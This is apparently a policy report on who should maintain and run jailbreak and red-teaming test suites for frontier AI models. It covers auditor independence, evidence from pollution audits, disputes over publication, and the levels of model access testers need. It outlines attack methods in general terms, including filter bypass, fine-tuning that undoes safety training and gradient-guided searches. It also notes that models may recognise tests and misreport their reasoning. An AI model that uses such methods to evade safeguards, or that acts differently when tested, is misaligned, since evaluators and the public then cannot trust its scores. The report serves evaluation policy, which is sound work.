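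The secrecy would also make scores harder to trust. Developers would choose their own verifiers, so they could look for one whose tests were kind to their models. This could distort results even if every auditor was honest. Suppose five auditors test a model with a true attack success rate of 10%, and small differences in their methods spread their results around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the five will on average be about 1.16 standard deviations below the true rate:

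10 − (1.16 × 3) ≈ 6.5

A developer that always hired the auditor with the lowest result would report about 6.5% instead of 10%, even if no one cheated. The bias would be larger if the auditors' methods differed more, and two published results on the same model, 0.89 and 0.31, suggest that methods can differ a great deal.

The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this. The under secretary would write minimum requirements for all assessments and could order an extra one to reproduce a verifier's findings, though a second auditor can reproduce a result only if it can run the same tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and a body to audit the auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, says outside evaluations also need measurement standards and a clear division of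 responsibilities (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

### One suite or several

Requiring every auditor to use the same attacks would save money and make scores comparable, but it would also let a developer prepare for every auditor at once. Audits would become fixed checklists, which penetration testers learned to avoid.

A common core with private additions would probably work better. Every auditor would use the same harness, grader and counting rule and run the same modest set of held-out tests. Each would then attack the model in its own way and report those results separately. Buyers and regulators could compare models on the core score and use the private results to check whether a model that scored well had just been prepared for the core tests.

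The shared core would also help catch auditors' mistakes. If two auditors ran it on the same model snapshot and got clearly different scores, at least one had probably made a mistake, which could be found before the scores influenced a release. If their suites were entirely private, nobody could tell whether a difference came from the auditor or the model.

Auditors would need a reason to contribute to the core. A licensing authority could require them to hand over each attack a set time after the developer fixed the flaw, when the attack would be worth less to them but still useful to others. The core could also pay for attacks. Gray Swan's 2025 prizes came to less than $3 for each successful attack, so ordinary attacks need not be expensive, although ones that take rare expertise would cost far more. Sharing the expense has some precedent in food and consumer product safety, from which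 *Frontier AI Auditing* draws the lesson that an industry should invest jointly in its testing infrastructure.

Gray Swan has the most relevant experience of running such a core, but the core should belong to an organisation that does not sell audits. If a firm that competes for audits owned it, the other auditors would have to send their best attacks to a rival and rely on it for tests they needed to keep their licences. If that firm failed or lost its own licence, all of them would lose the core together. The private attacks can stay with the auditors.

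## The case for dividing the work among several bodies

An organisation suited to one part of maintaining an attack suite is often poorly suited to another. Developers can pay for good engineers but have a stake in where the pass mark is set. Intelligence agencies know what attackers want but can publish little of it. Dividing the work would let each organisation do the part it is suited to, and no single body would do all three of defining safety, building the test and reporting the score.

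### The Council on Foreign Relations proposal

CFR published the clearest version of this idea on 23 July 2026, nine days after Hassabis's essay. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA and a former chief AI adviser at NIST. They want separate funding for standards and tools, and they want organisations with a record of serving the public to run the tests. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute that can do classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights. The two would coordinate evaluators already working in governments, universities and nonprofits.

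Developers would promise money and access in the same multi-year agreements, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Access would include systems a company uses only internally. Such an agreement would bind a company that changed its mind, but it might not survive government pressure like the pressure that interrupted AISI's testing in September.

The proposal also calls for deciding early how to handle secrets. A small group with security clearances would use intelligence about real attackers to advise the test designers, but the government would not write the tests. The public would see ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. The cleared group's advice would give a maintainer outside government some of the knowledge that makes a government institute attractive. However, a test based on intelligence can reveal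 that intelligence to anyone who reads it, so some tests would probably have to stay with the cleared group.

The rest of the design is meant to build trust. Conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers would discourage evaluators from treating the job as a step towards working for a developer. Allied governments and public interest groups would have seats. The new body would certify a company's testing process and continuous monitoring rather than a single version of a model, and would say openly that its early results were provisional.

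The proposal is least clear about where standards end and tools begin. A harness is a tool, but a list of forbidden requests and a grading rule partly define what "safe" means. If engineers paid by developers decide which political requests a model should refuse, company money still shapes the standard. The standards body should therefore choose the test goals and decide what counts as a successful attack, and the engineers should write the code. The existing documents for the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* would fit this division. One explains how to score a reply and another states which scores count as violations, so different bodies could own them.

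### How MLCommons works

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium of more than 125 companies, universities and researchers that builds shared tests for AI. According to its *Get Involved*, as of 2025 a company with 500 or more employees pays $90,000 to join and $90,000 a year, and gets a vote. University faculty join free and can vote. A nonprofit or government body with 500 or more employees pays the same fees as the company but cannot vote. If MLCommons became the maintainer, it would need different voting rules for the attack suite, because the organisations with the least to gain from a high score are among those that cannot vote.

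The working group behind AILuminate, MLCommons' family of safety tests for chatbots, is free and open to anyone. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, RAND and many universities among the organisations whose staff have taken part.

According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the ordinary safety test has 12,000 public prompts and 12,000 hidden ones in each language. Developers can practise on the public set, but they can publish a grade under the MLCommons name only after a run on the hidden set with a private grader. The grade compares the model with a reference system, and "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations. If the reference system gave unsafe replies 10% of the time, a model that did so 14% of the time would still be "Good".

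A developer receives the final grades but not the hidden prompts its model failed. Withholding the prompts protects the test but makes errors hard to challenge. OpenAI found that its grader was unfair to Claude only because its staff read the replies. MLCommons will discuss a disputed score, but a neutral reviewer with access to the failed items would be a better safeguard.

MLCommons argues that its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of several outside companies to write prompts limit conflicts of interest. It also believes that developers have little long-term incentive to cheat, which seems optimistic when grades could affect sales. For the first release, it let sponsors choose to appear in the public results, so a company could get onto the list by paying, though this doesn't mean sponsors got better grades.

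MLCommons has some experience with antitrust law. Since 2020 it has reported membership changes to the US Justice Department as a joint research venture (Federal Register, 2025). The law behind these filings can limit antitrust damages to the actual loss instead of three times that loss, but it does not make an illegal agreement legal.

### What it has done on attacks

In MLCommons's draft jailbreak test in 2025, all 39 models did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. In February 2026, MLCommons followed with a classification of attacks by how they work. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that without such a classification, famous jailbreaks crowd out less visible ones and an auditor cannot tell what a test suite has missed.

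The first full results came in October. The team took 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and sent them to eight open-weight models both plainly and in disguised forms. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack

Under attack, the average share of safe replies fell by 7.57 percentage points, from 88.92% to 81.35%. The three smaller models fell by about 21 points on average, while three of the five larger ones gave more safe replies under attack. Those three may have recognised the attacks, failed to understand them or given replies that the grader misread, and the team could not tell which.

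The grader's errors are a serious problem. On human-marked replies, it missed 16.4% of unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied to the whole test, a perfectly safe model would appear to give unsafe replies 37.9% of the time, yet the measured rate under attack was only 18.65%. The marked sample must therefore differ from the full test, probably because it contained more difficult replies, so nobody can use these error rates to correct the published scores. The team says that the absolute rates are imprecise but considers the grader stable enough to compare models. It plans to have people check a larger set of replies, among other improvements.

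MLCommons keeps the attacks secret but lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them, and one member organisation has already reviewed the code. A restricted suite needs this kind of outside review. But the benchmark uses only known attacks, each sent as a single text message, and doesn't test agents.

It also leaves out closed models, partly because providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing and partly because providers could keep the prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, shows that outsiders can test such models. FAR.AI tried to get four of them to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. MLCommons plans to add closed models later, but until then its suite cannot compare most of the models that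 governments worry about.

### Who would hold the tools in other plans

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would give the government most of the work. The group's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal regulator that would set minimum standards and at first do all the examining, so it would presumably hold the testing tools too. Once enough private verifiers were accredited, the government and one verifier chosen by the developer would each examine every area of risk. In a final phase, two verifiers would do this instead, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

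Assigning each developer a verifier would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one. The government would also keep doing some of the examinations, partly so that it could reproduce the verifiers' work. To do that, it would need a shared test suite or a rule requiring verifiers to hand over their tests.

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 relies on CAISI to test models before release and to create the testing methods with developers. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that many of these methods do not exist yet. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if testing missed its deadline. A model could therefore be released untested if the maintainer delivered its tools late.

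Khan argues that the government could acquire the access, methods and staff to evaluate models alone, so joint development is a choice made for speed. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessment might also be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. The American centre's troubles have weakened this argument, though the tools would at least remain available through such troubles if another body held them.

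### Following one attack through the system

Suppose a university group finds a new way to disguise requests so that several frontier models help with fraud. MLCommons would collect and check the attack, a secure research centre would store the working prompts, an independent evaluator would run them, and a standards body would interpret the score.

Collecting the attack is fairly easy if it fits the existing categories. MLCommons (2026) invites outside researchers to propose new jailbreaks for future releases. The university should send the prompts through a private channel and only a general description to the open working group, because anyone can join the group, including attackers. But its classification covers only single-message attacks. If this one needs a long conversation or text hidden on a web page, MLCommons could turn it away, and no other body would have to accept it.

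MLCommons then repeats the attack on other models and has people grade some of the replies. This can fail for ordinary technical reasons: for its October benchmark, the team could not always reproduce published success rates, and it left out one attack because the grader could not handle it. The checkers also need to judge how dangerous the attack is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a severity scale based on what a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. A common scale would help, but the developers' own industry body wrote this one, so the standards body should decide what follows from each rating.

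The next handover, to the secure centre, is the most dangerous. Even if the centre guards its copy of the attack well, other copies may remain on a student's laptop and the checkers' computers. Each organisation may also assume that another has warned the developers. One named person should therefore be responsible for handling the attack until the case is closed, and every organisation should use the same identifier for it, as they do with CVE identifiers for software flaws.

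Warning developers also affects the test, because they may block only the prompts they were warned about. For a less serious attack, the evaluator could test fixed snapshots of the models first and warn the developers a few days later. If people are at immediate risk, the warning has to come first, even though this makes the score less meaningful.

The evaluator has to run secret prompts on a model whose weights are also secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to do this. In August, Google put one of its Gemini Flash Lite models and the evaluators' prompts in a protected computing environment, where Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute supplied the prompts, according to OpenMined, which provided the software. This approach suits divided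 custody well, but the pilot ran on Google's own cloud service, so outsiders have to be able to verify the protections themselves.

Finally, the evaluator publishes the attack success rate, the developer gets the details, and the standards body decides whether the model passed. But that decision would mean little if the standards body had based its pass mark on an older version of the grader.

### Delay, cost and influence

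In this example, the attack is handed over four times, from the university to MLCommons, then to the secure centre, the evaluator and the standards body. If each handover took a week to arrange, the attack would spend 28 days waiting, almost all of the 30 days that Hassabis's plan allows for reviewing a model. The work is slow even within one organisation. MLCommons took eight months to get from its classification to its October results. The bodies would need to agree on contracts, clearances and deadlines before an attack arrived, and let evaluators start on urgent attacks while checking continued.

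CFR's proposal has no budget. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each paid MLCommons' ordinary annual fee, they would contribute $540,000 a year. Six rounds of prizes like Gray Swan's would use $240,000 of that, leaving $300,000 for staff, computing and everything else. That is far too little, so developers would have to pay much more than normal dues. Each body would also need its own managers, lawyers and security. Auditors would save money by sharing a test suite, which would offset some of these costs.

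Developers could also influence the results by choosing what to fund. If the standards body required models to resist prompt injection but developers paid only for jailbreak tests, evaluators could not use the shared suite to check that requirement. Developers should therefore pay into a common fund without choosing individual projects, and the standards body should decide which classes of attack the fund must cover. The standards body should also have some money of its own, from outside the industry, to pay for tests that the engineers neglect.

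## Whether the maintainer can be independent of those it tests

A common fund would stop a developer from paying only for the tests it likes, but the developer could still pick a friendly evaluator, cut off access after a bad score or insist on editing the report. A maintainer's independence therefore depends on who pays, who chooses the tester, who can withdraw access and who decides what to publish. Maintainers are often independent in only some of these ways. A government institute, for instance, doesn't need a developer's money, but it usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

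Pressure on a maintainer can also do more damage than pressure on a single evaluator, because everyone who uses a biased test suite unknowingly repeats its bias.

### How the candidates compare

| Maintainer | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who can withdraw access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic or community group | Grant-makers, sometimes including developers | Nobody, since anyone can run the tests | The developer, by closing accounts | The researchers |
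| Body the developers fund | The developers | The body, or auditors it certifies | Each developer | The body's members |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | The developer, sometimes at another government's request | The institute and its ministers |
| Independent auditor | Often the developer, sometimes charities | Usually the developer | The developer | Whoever the contract names |
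| Several bodies, as CFR proposes | Developers for tools, others for standards | A coordinator outside the industry | The developer, unless a contract binds it | The evaluators, except for classified details |

None of the candidates can stop a developer from withdrawing access to a closed model. On the other three questions, academic groups do best, though a company that takes over an open toolkit can neglect the tests it dislikes. Government institutes face political pressure instead of commercial pressure, as CAISSI's troubles show. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would leave payment and the choice of auditors to a body the developers founded.

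Independent auditors are the most exposed, because a single client can control all four. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announces an arrangement that comes close to this. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays for the work and grants the access. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The AI Evaluator Forum letter, published the same day as the announcement, says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, which would probably rule Accenture out. Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better and said it was paying directly because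 neither existed yet.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, India. From 1996, certain highly polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happened when the plants no longer hired their own auditors.

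Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. Despite these safeguards, a plant could still choose an auditor it expected to be lenient. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

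The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
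- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old rules, much of what the auditors reported was false. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, they put 93% of plants within the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, the false reports show up as a gap:

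false compliance = share of readings within the limit according to auditors − share within the limit according to back-checks

For plants under the old rules, the gap was 28.8 percentage points (84.5% − 55.7%). The new rules cut it by 23.4 points, or about 80%, to 5.4 points.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the plant had not hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

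The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), which the research network J-PAL gives as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

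In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditors have a say. Plants still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, but they can no longer use that money to choose who inspects them.

### How far the trial applies to AI

An AI developer that hires its own evaluator creates much the same conflict of interest, but independence would probably bring less than the 80% improvement seen in Gujarat. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented readings, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything like that, so there is probably less fabrication to eliminate.

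The trial also tested the four changes together, so it cannot show whether pooled payment would work alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would work, because an auditor whom nobody checks could pocket the extra money or accept a bribe as well. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random.

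Back-checks work well for chimneys because a second person can repeat the measurement with the same kind of instrument. In AI testing, a shared suite would be the common instrument. A back-check can catch an auditor who misuses the suite, but not a fault in the suite itself. If developers had influenced the suite's grader, the auditor and the back-checker would report the same inflated score. The maintainer therefore needs to be even more independent than the auditors.

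Small numbers are another difficulty. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, far more than there are evaluators able to test a frontier model. If checkers repeat a random 20% of results, the chance that they repeat at least one of an auditor's k false results is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

For an auditor with ten false readings, this chance is 89%. An AI evaluator might do only two audits in a year, and if both were wrong, the chance would be 36%. A maintainer should therefore rerun part of every audit, which would be practical because there would be so few.

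Gujarat's regulator could also punish a plant that failed. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the trial filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or no longer qualified, but others protested or took the risk. A developer in a voluntary scheme has even less to lose by refusing to be tested. More truthful scores may also do little for safety if nothing happens to a company whose model does badly.

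### Credit ratings and brokers

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower, or issuer, usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting bias. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The other compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

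Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, issuers had to pay the rating agencies up front, and Congress later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to clients they rated. Neither change stopped issuers from choosing their own agency. An AI maintainer could easily adopt both rules, but the Gujarat results suggest that the larger problem is the client's power to choose, which these rules would not address.

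FINRA, the model for Hassabis's plan, shows that an industry-funded body can be under more outside control. Brokers that deal with the American public generally have to belong to it, and their fees fund it. Its board has more members from outside the industry than from inside it. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most changes to its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. A broker that dislikes a finding cannot leave FINRA and carry on with the same business, but a developer could leave the Standards Authority and go on selling models.

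### Antivirus testing and the NSS Labs case

Antivirus testing is the closest precedent, because outsiders also attack those products and publish results that can affect sales. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit founded in 2008, includes both the companies that sell the software and the laboratories that test it. Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO* notes that the vendors outnumber the testers. AMTSO's testing standard is voluntary.

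The testing laboratory NSS Labs gave CrowdStrike's Falcon product a "caution" rating in early 2017. TechTarget reports that CrowdStrike called the testing faulty and incomplete and asked a court to block the report. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published the report.

In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO and three cybersecurity vendors, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It alleged that the vendors had threatened not to do business with testers who voted against the AMTSO standard, according to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*. NSS Labs (2019) said it had believed that some vendors were conspiring to avoid independent tests and using AMTSO's protocols to make friendlier testers look legitimate.

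A federal judge dismissed the antitrust claims in August 2019. According to TechTarget, the judge found that NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market, or that ESET and AMTSO had taken part in it. The standards might also have had legitimate justifications (Koenig, 2019, *Symantec, Cyber Standards Org Delete Lab's Antitrust Suit*). NSS Labs filed an amended complaint in October but dropped the case on 3 December, according to Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019). In a separate settlement with CrowdStrike, NSS Labs retracted its test results, admitted that they were incomplete and apologised.

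No court found that the vendors had organised a boycott, and CrowdStrike had a reasonable complaint about the test. An independent tester can still be wrong, so a maintainer should give developers a quick way to challenge a score without going to court. But it should not let developers outvote the testers on how the test works. Even if the vendors in AMTSO behaved perfectly, their majority made the accusation easy to believe. The ordinary voting rules at MLCommons, which exclude large nonprofits and government bodies, could raise the same suspicion about an attack suite.

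### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices might take secrets to a rival.

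*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies held this position until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. But it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work, and this may well apply to Accenture. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

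Companies have good reasons to keep some things confidential. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. A rival that learned how a company trains its models could save years of expensive work. If every finding might become public, company staff would probably show evaluators less.

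Deciding what to withhold is harder when a secret is also evidence of risk. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings as saying that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Readers of METR's November report on Anthropic could not see most of its most informative evidence because it was redacted.

An attack suite should cause fewer of these disputes than a review of a whole company, because its scores, and the details needed to interpret them, reveal little about how a company trained its model. A developer that wants to suppress them is more likely to be protecting its reputation than its trade secrets.

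### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel able to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

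The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed. Both could be partly right, since someone can have good reasons to talk to an evaluator and still mishandle a document. Either way, other employees may be unsure what they can safely say. They would then probably say less, and the evaluator might never learn which weaknesses to test. A company that invites evaluators should therefore give its staff a written rule about what they may share and a protected channel for sharing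 it.

### Evaluators' funding and personal ties

Some evaluators avoid depending on developers by taking money from philanthropists, but critics object to this too. In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) reports that many safety research organisations take funding from groups focused on existential risk, employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, and accept free use of the companies' models for their research. Sceptics in the industry also say that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

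Curi describes some of the personal ties. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face breach, which involved OpenAI's models, is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating their models.

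These replies are reasonable but incomplete. A marriage or a former job does not show that a finding is wrong, and a rule against hiring anyone from a frontier company would exclude many of the people who know how to attack its models. But METR's answer about funding doesn't cover free use of models, which a company can stop providing. A maintainer should list such support alongside its cash funding and keep people with close ties to a company out of decisions about its scores.

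The objection to effective altruist funders is partly about their priorities. A funder worried about human extinction has no obvious reason to make a developer's model look safe, but may care more about attacks that help someone build a biological weapon than about ordinary fraud. A maintainer that relied on such funders could produce accurate scores for a lopsided set of tests. Adding funders with other priorities, or reserving a minimum share of the budget for each class of attack, would reduce this problem without excluding anyone for their beliefs.

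### Comparing the remedies

Pooled fees look like the easiest improvement, because a large developer has already said it would prefer them. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up evaluation. Anthropic's share alone is at least $200 million a year, 20 times CAISSI's budget, so the industry has enough money for a serious pool. However, a pool with few contributors is fragile. One company's departure would cut the budget by a sixth if six companies paid equally, and by a third if only three did. The maintainer would need reserves so that no company could pressure it by threatening to leave.

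Random assignment is a stronger protection but harder to use, because AI evaluators specialise and a lottery could send biologists to examine a cyber system. An outside body could instead draw lots among the evaluators qualified for each job. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an assignment of more than a year may work better where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

The companies' fear of leaks complicates this. One idea under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had two evaluators, they would need 12 organisations, the same number as the AI Evaluator Forum has members. The rule would also prevent an evaluator whose attack worked on one company's model from immediately trying it on the others. Restricting individuals instead of whole organisations would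 lessen both problems. Another idea is to have company staff watch the evaluators at work, which might protect secrets but would discourage employees from speaking frankly.

Random assignment is better started with the evaluators who run the shared suite. An evaluator who only sends tests to a model and grades the replies sees few trade secrets and needs little time to learn about the company. Developers could still help choose the specialists who work inside their offices, as long as they had no say over who ran the shared suite.

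Fixed rules for redaction would help with publication. The contract could list what a company may remove, such as working attacks and details of training, and set a date when each cut expires. The list would never include scores, settings or error rates. OpenAI lets evaluators mention large cuts, so readers can learn that something is missing, but not whether it matters. A neutral person who had read the full report could say whether the missing material would change the conclusion. Anthropic's right to approve reports from new firms should also have an end date, because otherwise a firm could count as new indefinitely. Companies may be able to accept more openness than they sought in October. According to Stan, one contract that Reuters saw states that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent.

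None of these remedies would stop a developer from withdrawing access or offering less than it promised, a complaint about OpenAI's pilot in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Without a law like the one that ties brokers to FINRA, a contract could require a year's notice before a company left. The maintainer could also announce the departure and keep testing the company's public models as a paying customer, if the terms of service allowed it.

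## How much access to models the testing needs

A developer can honour its contract with a tester while showing them very little of its model. Until early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the most advanced models relied mainly on black-box access, which lets auditors only send inputs and read outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors with only this access will miss problems they could find with the weights, the training data or the company's own test results. Developers worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal the model. The right level of access therefore depends on what testers can learn from it and how safely a developer can provide it.

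### What each level of access adds

Black-box access, the lowest level, is enough to run every fixed attack in a suite or hold a competition like Gray Swan's. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and lists among its advantages that the same test works on any company's model and that the results show how the system would behave in practice. But a tester can't tell whether a refusal came from the model itself or from a separate filter that checks messages going in and out.

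A tester at the next level also sees token probabilities, the chance the model gives each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting its reply by agreeing to a harmful request. A tester who sees only the replies would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). With token probabilities, the tester can read that figure from a single try. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, suggest that this precision could partly make up for a short testing period.

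Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can show whether it failed a task because it lacked the skill or because it chose not to try. They can also show that it recognised that it was being tested. This evidence is not conclusive, because models often give inaccurate accounts of how they reached their decisions.

Some testers get a version without safety filters. The developer may switch off the separate filters, or supply a "helpful-only" model that it never trained to refuse. Either version helps a tester work out which defence is stopping attacks. In a hypothetical example, one product's filter blocks 95% of attacks and its model refuses half of the rest, while another product's filter blocks half and its model refuses 95% of the rest. In both cases 2.5% of attacks succeed, so a tester with ordinary access would give the products the same score.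 If an attacker finds a way around the filters, the success rate rises to 50% for the first product and 5% for the second.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. It can show whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only taught the model not to display it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Testing this way matters most if customers can fine-tune the model themselves or if the weights might leak, and less if the model is well guarded and nobody outside the company can alter it.

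A tester with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the model's response, and use this to guide the search for an attack. Such searches often produce text that looks like nonsense, which a human red-teamer would be very unlikely to try. The tester can also study what information the model uses. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' politics. Sample replies can reveal pandering but cannot rule it out. If a second program could not predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity, the tester would have better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

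### Why a failed search from outside is weak evidence

A tester who finds no working attack may have tested a secure model or may have searched badly. How reassuring the failure is depends on how likely the search was to find a weakness if there was one. If w is the chance of a serious weakness before the search, and d is the chance that the search would find it, the chance that a weakness remains after a failed search is

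w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular weakness. If a black-box search would find an existing weakness 30% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance only to 41%. A failed search that used the model's internals would lower it to 9%, assuming such searches find an existing weakness 90% of the time. These detection rates are hypothetical, and nobody has measured them for frontier models.

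Testers with internal access will probably find working attacks at a higher rate. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different messages of 20 tokens. A black-box tester has to guess which inputs are worth trying, while a tester with the weights can calculate which changes bring an attack closer to working.

Testers with full access can also alter the model's internal activity directly, instead of looking for a message that would have the same effect. This is easier than a real attack, so a model that withstands it will probably withstand ordinary messages, but the evidence for this comes mainly from image-recognition models. A model that fails such a test may still be safe in practice, because there may be no message that would produce the same internal activity.

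Testers who have access to the weights still need human attackers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that people write some of the most effective attacks on language models, and people did better than automated search in tests by Nasr and colleagues. A maintainer that had to choose between access to the weights and a large pool of skilled attackers might reasonably choose the attackers.

### What companies have given outside testers

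Casper and colleagues reviewed what deeper access to models lets testers do. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues looked at what access testers were getting. They read published evaluation reports, standards and research on open-weight models, and consulted experts. They divided access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. The first gives testers black-box access plus reasoning traces, a helpful-only version of the model, the option to switch off filters, and copies of the model from different stages of training. Testers also get basic information, such as the model's standing instructions, and at least 20 business days. The second level adds token probabilities, fine-tuning and a detailed account of the company's own tests. The third adds full access to the model's internal activity, the company's complete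 test reports and more than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates, the second for large jumps in ability, and the third when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

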